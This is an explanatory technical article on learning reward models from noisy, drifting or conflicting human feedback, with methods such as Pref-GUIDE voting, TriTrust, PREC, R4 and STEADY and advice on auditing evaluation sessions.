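| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

Each group's share of the winning votes is close to its share of the evaluators, so no group dominated the result, but the groups may still have differed in accuracy. If the top, middle and bottom groups voted with the winning side 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, their shares would be 32%, 40% and 28%, so even a ten-point difference in agreement barely changes the table. Fifty models voting at random would also produce proportional shares. The votes also decide which side wins, so a group can contribute its full share to a wrong answer.

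### When more people make the answer worse

Averaging works best when people's errors are independent, as accidental clicks usually are. If 50 models err independently and each has a 60% chance of ranking the better clip higher, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, tied 4% and wrong 6%.

People also share habits. For instance, many evaluators may praise visible motion, and so prefer an agent that rushes past a side corridor to one that stops to look into it. If each model has a 40% chance of being right about such pairs, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 50 is right 6% of the time, so adding people makes the wrong answer look more certain.

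Even a modest overlap between errors limits the benefit. If every two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n people is as reliable as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. For 50 people and a correlation of 0.2, this is 4.6. No number of additional people would bring it above 5.

The models in Pref-GUIDE can also share errors unrelated to the evaluators' opinions. If GUIDE's lag correction was too short for a game, many of the 50 models will have learned to score a recovery below the mistake it corrected, and voting will keep the error.

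Researchers can check for shared errors with a small set of pairs whose correct order they know from careful replay. Suppose models of two people's judgments each get 20% of these pairs wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4% of the pairs. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the two people together provide little more information than one.

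### Learning whom to trust, ignore or invert

Pref-GUIDE Voting gives every model the same weight. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead learn how far to trust each person while training the reward model. Their method, TriTrust, adds a trust value α to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(this person prefers A to B) = σ(α × [r(A) − r(B)])

If A scores 2 points above B, a person with a trust of 1 should choose A 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a trust of 0 and 12% for a trust of −1. When someone with negative trust prefers B, training raises the score of A. TriTrust uses all of a person's labels, whereas the filters described earlier assess each label separately.

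The trust values are learned from the same labels as the reward model. For example, when the score difference is 2 and a person's trust is 0, an answer that agrees with the scores pushes their trust up with a strength of 1, and an answer that contradicts them pushes it down just as strongly. If someone answers at random, these effects cancel out and their trust stays near zero. People don't need to label the same pairs, because all their labels train one shared reward model.

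The formula doesn't determine the direction of the scores, because reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Three reliable people and one who reverses every answer therefore look the same as one reliable person and three who reverse every answer, with the opposite goal. TriTrust follows the majority because it starts with equal trust in everyone and all scores at zero, so the larger group determines the direction of the first updates.

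Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each labelled separate pairs. Over 200 runs per mixture, the method learned the right direction this often:

| Four experts | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered those who gave reversed judgments, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random starting scores helped only when the majority was wrong, because they sometimes favoured the reliable minority by chance.

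The researchers then trained simulated robots, averaging the main results over ten runs. When one of four experts gave reversed labels, TriTrust reached about 85% success at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. On a running task, TriTrust earned about 800 points and RIME, the best of the others, earned at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth expert answered at random. Neither RIME nor PEBBLE uses information about who gave each label, so these tests favour a method that does.

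A reversed expert can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed one led to a reward of 533. Replacing the reversed expert with a third random one lowered it to 263. The same kind of replacement lowered the reward in three of the four cases tested, and the average change over all four was a drop of 98 points. However, inverting an expert's answers only works if the expert reverses them consistently. When an expert reversed only a quarter or half of their answers, trust settled near zero or slightly above it.

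Most human errors depend on the situation. For example, someone may judge exploration well but misread everything after the treasure appears. Other errors are constant, as when an evaluator mixes up the ends of the scale and reverses every answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a single reliability value stays fixed across contexts, a limit TriTrust shares. A related method for language models, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), alternates between estimating each person's reliability and estimating the true preference behind conflicting votes, which can include ties.

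TriTrust also can't distinguish a person who reverses the scale from one who wants the opposite of what most people want. If three people prefer a fast robot and a fourth prefers a slow one, TriTrust can learn negative trust for the fourth person and count their votes for slowness as votes for speed.

### When people want different things

Voting can leave a minority's preferences with no effect on the agent's behaviour, though it doesn't invert them. Suppose 35 people want a delivery robot to move quickly and 15 want it to move slowly. The soft label of 0.70 reflects the disagreement, but the robot won't move slowly 30% of the time. It learns whichever behaviour scores highest, so it will always move quickly unless another part of the reward favours slowness.

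*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to training one shared policy, and cites Pref-GUIDE as a method that combines several people's preferences into one. The objection matters less for GUIDE's games, where everyone judged progress towards the same goal and most disagreement was probably error, than for a robot that serves people with different needs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that designers have to decide whether to preserve disagreement or average it out, and that they often don't state their reasons for such choices.

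Kim and colleagues' answer, PREC, trains one reward model and one policy for each group of similar users. The designer chooses the number of groups, and the method works as follows:

1. A network learns to represent behaviour from everyone's recordings, without using their labels.
2. The computer assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
3. Each group's model trains mainly on its members' labels. Labels from everyone else count for 5%, which steadies groups with few members.
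4. The computer repeats the second and third steps for eight rounds, then trains a policy for each group.

Small differences in predicted probability compound over many labels. If one model gives each of a user's 50 labels a 70% chance and another gives each a 60% chance, the first gives the full set a probability over 2,000 times higher.

The tests used 30 simulated users who gave different weights to qualities such as energy use and steady posture. These users labelled single clips good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Kim and colleagues scored how well the groups matched the users' true preferences, where 1 means perfect separation and about 0 means the groups overlap. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best simpler method scored 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27.

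With 50 to 100 labels per user, PREC with three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than either a single shared model or a separate model for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. Some users were still poorly served. On a four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%.

The best choice depended on how much feedback each person gave. On a hopping robot, PREC generally did well with 10 to 50 labels per user, although a single shared model was best or nearly best for the least satisfied users when there were few labels. With 500 labels per user, training a separate model for each user gave the highest average satisfaction. GUIDE's evaluators each gave more than 500 ratings, but neighbouring ratings overlap in content and share errors, so they carry less information than the same number of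 separate judgments.

Kim and Choi point out that even when reward models are accurate, some people's are harder to train a policy on, so those people can be underserved. Their method starts training for these people from policies that already suit someone else. For 12 simulated users who preferred different running speeds, this raised average satisfaction from 0.34 with ordinary training to 0.51. Neither PREC nor this method has results from real people.

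Before separating evaluators into groups, researchers need to know whether an unusual judgment is a preference or an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting people by their own consistency, for example when they answer the same question at different times or in a different wording. This protects a minority view better than weighting by agreement with the majority does, but it also protects a consistent misunderstanding. Checking both kinds of agreement helps to decide what to do:

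| | Others mostly agree | Others mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The person repeats their own judgments | Give full weight | Ask the person about a few replayed clips |
| The person often contradicts themselves | Give less weight | Give little weight |

Pref-GUIDE Voting already produces much of the information needed to find groups among the evaluators. All 50 models judge the same pairs, so researchers can count how often any two models agree. If the models fall into two groups that agree on 85% of pairs internally but only 55% with each other, the evaluators may be applying two standards. Replaying some of the disputed clips to people from both groups would show why they disagree. If one group misunderstood the game or reversed the scale, the researchers can correct or discard its labels. If the two groups want different behaviour, each should have its own vote and its own final reward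 model.

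## Checking how much useful signal was lost

Every step from matching reactions to counting votes removes some information along with the noise, and the window removes the most. A ten-minute session with two ratings a second gives 1,200 clips, which could form 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. A window of ten clips keeps only the pairs that are at most nine clips apart, which leaves 10,755 pairs, or 1.5% of the total.

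Many of the missing pairs would have had wrong labels, because the evaluator's standard changed between the two ratings. But they were the only direct evidence of whether the agent did better at the end of the session than at the start.

### Linking clips that are minutes apart

The first and last clips are 1,199 places apart, and one comparison spans at most nine places, so a chain between them needs at least 134 comparisons. If each comparison adds an independent error of the same size, the error over the whole chain is about 12 (√134) times the error of one comparison.

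A session contains many overlapping chains. In *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, Chen (2023) combines them by treating each comparison as an electrical resistor between two clips. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel chains lower the total. With enough data, the standard error of the difference between two clips' scores is roughly the square root of the resistance between them. A single comparison of two equally good clips has a resistance of 4.

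The table applies this to a ten-minute session. Its figures hold if every clip has its own score, clips are about equally good, the computer uses each pair once, and errors are independent. The last column is for an evaluator who becomes steadily stricter, by 1 point in total over the session.

| Window | Different pairs | Share of all pairs | Shortest chain from first to last clip | Standard error of their score difference | Drift across the window |
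|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clips (2.5 s) | 4,790 | 0.7% | 300 | 13 | 0.003 |
| 10 clips (5 s) | 10,755 | 1.5% | 134 | 4.2 | 0.008 |
| 36 clips (18 s) | 41,370 | 5.8% | 35 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 120 clips (1 min) | 135,660 | 19% | 11 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Whole session | 719,400 | 100% | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |

A standard error of 4.2 is too large to rank the first and last clips, since the evaluator would choose the better of two clips 95% of the time if their scores differed by only 3. Chen proved that when only nearby items in a line of n are compared, distant items become nearly as easy to rank as neighbours once comparisons reach about √n places. For 1,200 clips, that is 35 places, or 17 seconds, though this is only a rough guide because the proof leaves out constant factors. The table suggests that a window of 18 seconds would greatly reduce the error while letting in very little drift.

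Recurring situations also shorten the chain. A reward model scores a clip by what it shows, so if clips 100 and 1,100 show the agent entering similar dead ends, they get similar scores. The chain then needs 11 comparisons from the first clip to clip 100 and 12 from clip 1,100 to the last, or 23 instead of 134. Under the table's assumptions, this one recurrence cuts the standard error from 4.2 to about 2.

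Ji and Chen found many near-identical clips in distant parts of a session, so such links are probably common. They are probably rarest between the worst early behaviour and the best late behaviour, because an improved agent seldom repeats its first mistakes. A link can also be false if the network treats two clips as similar but they differ in something the evaluator cares about.

Skipping pairs from different attempts prevents misleading comparisons, but it also removes every link between attempts. If every attempt at Find Treasure lasts 15 seconds, the session has 40 attempts and 39 boundaries. Skipping the 45 pairs that cross each boundary removes 1,755 pairs and leaves 40 groups with no comparisons between them. Adding 10 to every score in one group would then change none of the predicted labels, so only situations that recur across groups keep their scores on a common scale.

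### Six losses and their symptoms

| What is lost | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow improvement | Ratings rise by 0.8 over ten minutes, but by only 0.006 across a window | The reward model scores early and late behaviour alike, though the agent finds the treasure more often |
| Absolute level | Ratings from −0.9 to −0.5 give the same labels as ratings from 0.5 to 0.9 | Clips from hopeless attempts score as high as clips from good ones |
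| Size of a preference | 0.9 against 0.1 gives the same label as 0.3 against 0.1 | The agent risks a serious mistake for a small gain |
| Later consequences | A detour looks bad for ten seconds and then pays off | The agent avoids detours that successful attempts contain |
| Separation between attempts | A clip beside the treasure beats one from the dark maze of the next attempt | Scores depend on how much of the maze is visible rather than on where the agent goes |
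| Rare behaviour | A filter deletes the few labels that favour looking into a side corridor | The model scores that behaviour badly, even though the evaluator approved of it |

Ratings alone can't separate slow improvement from drift, since both change the numbers gradually. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed how large drift can be when the behaviour stays the same. They asked 90 online workers to judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, without telling them that the second 100 clips were identical to the first 100. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

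Of the 45 people who gave numerical ratings, 25 had an average more than 0.5 points higher the second time, and 16 had an average more than 0.5 points lower. A rise in ratings is therefore weak evidence that an agent has improved. Repeated clips can help correct for these shifts, as the unchanged control idea did in the study of research ideas.

Losing the absolute level matters most when everything in a window is bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, note that a person comparing two poor behaviours can at best call them equal, which is also the label for two excellent ones. In Pref-GUIDE, the evaluator rates both as poor by holding the cursor near −1, but the computer discards that rating when it forms the comparison.

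The size of a preference matters when results are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 0, or a shortcut that gains 0.2 nine times out of ten and otherwise makes a loss. If the loss is 1, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 on average, so the agent should take it. If the loss is 3, the shortcut is worth −0.12 on average and the agent should refuse it, even though the three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases.

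The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one option is than another from how consistently people choose it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that consistency is the wrong measure. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats both improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, which is too few to measure consistency.

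### Adding a few comparisons across the session

After the session, an evaluator can make some of the missing comparisons by watching replays of clips from different minutes. They judge both clips in one sitting, so their earlier drift does not affect the comparison. Under the table's assumptions for a ten-clip window, comparing the first and last clips directly just once would cut the standard error of the difference between their scores from 4.2 to 1.8. Any one answer can be wrong, so it is safer to compare several early clips with several late ones.

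Ranking a small set of clips links clips from across the session. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the number of comparisons needed to build a full ranking in the obvious way grows with the square of the number of clips. For 20 clips, comparing every pair takes 190 answers. The evaluator can instead place each new clip by comparing it with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 69 answers, or under six minutes at five seconds each. A wrong answer early in the search can badly misplace a clip, so the evaluator should look over the finished list.

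The list also contains some information about how much the clips differ, because the gap between the best and worst clips must be at least as large as the gap between any two neighbours.

Liu and colleagues used four reference points for each new score. These were attempts the evaluator had already scored, two with similar predicted totals and two with similar movements. A robot learned to press a button using about 300 human scores. The trial was small, and the paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another. The trial did not include a version without the reference attempts, so it is unclear how much they helped.

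### Using the size of the rating difference

Pref-GUIDE already has the difference between two ratings and reduces it to a win, a loss or a tie. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to put such information into the loss. If Δ is the score of the preferred clip minus the score of the other, these are:

| Method | Loss | Effect of a stronger preference |
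|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | Training demands a larger score difference |
| Scaled loss | −m log σ(Δ) | The pair counts more in training |
| Soft label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | Training aims for a larger, but finite, score difference |

With a soft label p of 0.95, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 2.9. With a p of 0.65, it is lowest at a difference of 0.6. Scaling the loss sets no such target and mainly affects which label prevails when the labels of two pairs conflict.

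Someone has to choose these weights, and choices vary. Afsharrad and colleagues mention a system with weights of 1, 2 and 3, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 1, 3 and 10. Afsharrad and colleagues prefer to learn thresholds from the data instead. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 2 on either side of zero, and the first clip's score is higher by 1, the model predicts that the evaluator will call the first clip clearly better 27% of the time, slightly better 35%, equal 20% and worse 18%. With only one threshold on each side, the model is the Rao-Kupper model of ties.

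Their models predicted the strength of about 85% of unseen preferences to within one level. Those preferences were between texts written by language models, so the accuracy may differ for clips of an agent. For Pref-GUIDE, researchers could label a rating difference of 0.1 to 0.4 as slight and any larger difference as clear, and learn the thresholds separately for each evaluator.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people show how much better one robot path was than another. The robot learned significantly better from this feedback than from plain choices between paths, both in simulation and with real users. People found plain choices slightly easier to give.

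A rating difference of 0.8 may still mean something different in the second minute than in the ninth. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the strength of preferences only within a group, such as one person's answers or one session. Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and puts a fixed score of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this order.

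Suppose the evaluator preferred A to B strongly and C to D weakly, and the reward model gives these pairs score differences of 2 and 1. The probability of the observed order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

The opposite order of strength has a probability of 0.22. Training raises the probability of the observed order, which keeps both preferences in the right direction and makes the strong one larger. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

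In tests with artificial data, the method performed as well as Bradley-Terry training while using only 61% to 83% of the comparisons. The tests used simulated response times as the signal of preference strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, the advantage disappeared, so it came from the signal rather than the new loss. The method could use Pref-GUIDE's windows as groups and the rating differences as the signal, but this combination is untested.

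All these methods give the most influence to the largest differences, some of which are accidents. If the cursor slips from 0.4 to −0.8, the computer records a difference of 1.2, which is far larger than the difference for most real preferences. Researchers should therefore check for slips before they use the size of a difference.

### Learning from the rating scale itself

The method of Kharyal and colleagues, R4, does without pairs. People sort clips into classes such as bad, neutral and good, numbered from 0. Each round of training then has four steps:

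1. The computer picks one clip from each class.
2. The reward model scores every step, and the computer adds up the scores for each clip.
3. The computer ranks the clips by their totals, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. Training reduces the mean squared difference between these ranks and the clips' classes.

If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives training no useful gradient, so R4 uses approximate ranks that change smoothly with the scores.

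R4 can compare a clip rated bad in the first minute with one rated good in the ninth, so it keeps the absolute level and slow improvement, but also any drift in the ratings. The proof that R4 finds all and only the reward functions consistent with the ratings assumes that people sort clips without error by one fixed standard. In tests where the agent was learning, Kharyal and colleagues merged the lowest rating classes as the agent improved and added new ones for better behaviour. This helps when people need a finer scale for good behaviour, but it does not resolve a contradiction between two ratings of the same clip.

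With simulated ratings, R4 led to significantly higher final rewards than four other methods on four of six tasks, with five runs each. Three of those four methods learned from pairs of clips. Every method got the same number of answers, so an evaluator would have had to watch twice as many clips for the methods that used pairs. However, the simulated ratings had no errors.

Eight people also rated recordings of one or two simulated robots, 100 clips for each robot. R4 learned faster and reached higher rewards than an earlier rating method that pulls all clips in a class towards the same score. The recordings came from a fixed set, so the raters didn't have to adjust their standards as an agent learned. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes contained a single clip. R4 takes one clip from every class in each round, so it uses a lone clip every time, and a mistake in that clip's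 rating would do unusual harm.

Yu and colleagues designed STEADY to keep the 0-to-10 scale while handling shifts in how people rate. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average into a positive group and a negative group. It then adds each later rating to the group where it would make the distance between the two groups larger. This distance is how far the ratings in one group would have to move to match those in the other. STEADY gives a rating more weight if it is farther from the other group than its own group's average is, and less weight if it lies between the two averages.

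They trained one model on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot, where total reward could range from −50 to 14. These are STEADY's average advantages over the alternatives:

| How the alternative used feedback | STEADY's advantage |
|---|---|
| Good or bad, from the other 45 people | 4.22 |
| Numbers from 0 to 10, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Numbers above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 |
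| Numbers above the average of a 20-rating window count as good, the rest as bad | 6.07 |

The moving window did worst, even though the researchers tried sizes from 1 to 200 and chose the best. This is probably because it loses the absolute level of performance. When the robot does well for 20 clips in a row, the rule still labels roughly half of them bad. Pref-GUIDE is less vulnerable to this problem because it never labels a single clip as bad and its reward model can combine many windows. But the result suggests that it is risky to judge behaviour only against nearby clips.

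### Auditing a session

An audit should begin by measuring how consistently the evaluator repeats their own judgments. The repeated recordings that set the tie threshold can be used for this, and showing them once before and once after the live session will also reveal drift. In the button-pressing study, people repeated 76.3% of their good-or-bad judgments. On the 0-to-10 scale, they repeated 25.2% exactly, 58.2% to within 1 point and 77.7% to within 2. Yu and colleagues conclude that the scale is about as consistent as the two buttons if small mismatches don't count. These rates are hard to compare directly because someone choosing evenly at random would repeat a button 50% of the time and land within 2 points 40% of the time.

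Self-agreement also shows how often a reward model can match an evaluator's labels. If an evaluator orders a pair wrongly 10% of the time, independently at each viewing, their labels from two viewings will agree on 82% of pairs. A perfect model would match 90% of their labels. If a model matches more than that on held-out data, there is probably a leak between the training and test data.

Overlapping windows leak test data into the training data. If the program keeps every copy of a pair and tests on a random fifth of the labels, about 97% of the test labels have an exact copy in the training data. Zhang and colleagues held out whole attempts, which is better, but consecutive attempts still share the evaluator's mood and the agent's habits. It is safer to hold out blocks of time, such as the third and eighth minutes, and to drop any pair that crosses the edge of a block.

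With the test data separate, the researchers can vary the window and the tie threshold. Combining windows of 5, 10, 36 and 120 clips with thresholds of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gives 16 reward models per evaluator. Ji and Chen describe their models as small and say they take little compute to train, so training all 16 is practical. All 16 must be tested on the same comparisons, because a higher threshold leaves only easy pairs and makes a model look accurate on its own labels. Replayed comparisons from the held-out blocks work well for this if some pairs come from the same few seconds and others from different minutes. If a model does well on the nearby pairs but no better than chance on the distant ones, the window has removed too much useful signal.

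Any filter needs a control. If a filter deletes 2,000 comparisons, the researchers should also train models after deleting 2,000 at random, and repeat this with several random selections. If the filter deletes whole ratings, the control should delete whole ratings at random. A filter that does no better than random deletion has only made the dataset smaller. Weights based on the size of a difference need a similar control, in which the researchers shuffle the weights among the pairs.

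The next step is to list what the filter removed by type of behaviour. These are invented results for one session:

| Behaviour | Clips rated | Ratings removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a new corridor | 610 | 49 | 8% |
| Going back along a known corridor | 420 | 46 | 11% |
| Entering or leaving a dead end | 140 | 21 | 15% |
| Stopping to look into a side corridor | 30 | 21 | 70% |

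The filter removed only 11% of all ratings, but it removed most of the evidence about side corridors. If the evaluator confirms most of those 21 ratings on replay, the filter has been deleting corrections to the reward model. Making the same list for ties is also useful, because a threshold that is too high can hide a whole type of gradual progress.

The last test, which Ji and Chen used, compares how well agents trained on the reward model perform the task with how well agents trained by imitation and agents that learn only from the game do. The number of test attempts limits what this comparison can show. Zhang and colleagues tested each saved maze agent on 100 attempts. At a success rate of about 50%, the difference between two such agents has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be due to chance. In Bowling, they tested each saved agent on a single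 game of ten rolls, which is even less reliable.

Averages over evaluators can hide people for whom the method makes results worse, as Pref-GUIDE's weaker result in Find Treasure for all 50 evaluators suggests. Ji and Chen also plotted the share of evaluators whose agents reached each level of performance, which shows more of the variation between people. It is better still to compare results with comparisons and with imitation for each person. If someone's agent does worse with comparisons in repeated runs, the conversion has probably removed more useful signal than noise. The person's self-agreement, the distant test pairs and the list of removed behaviour should help show where that signal was lost.
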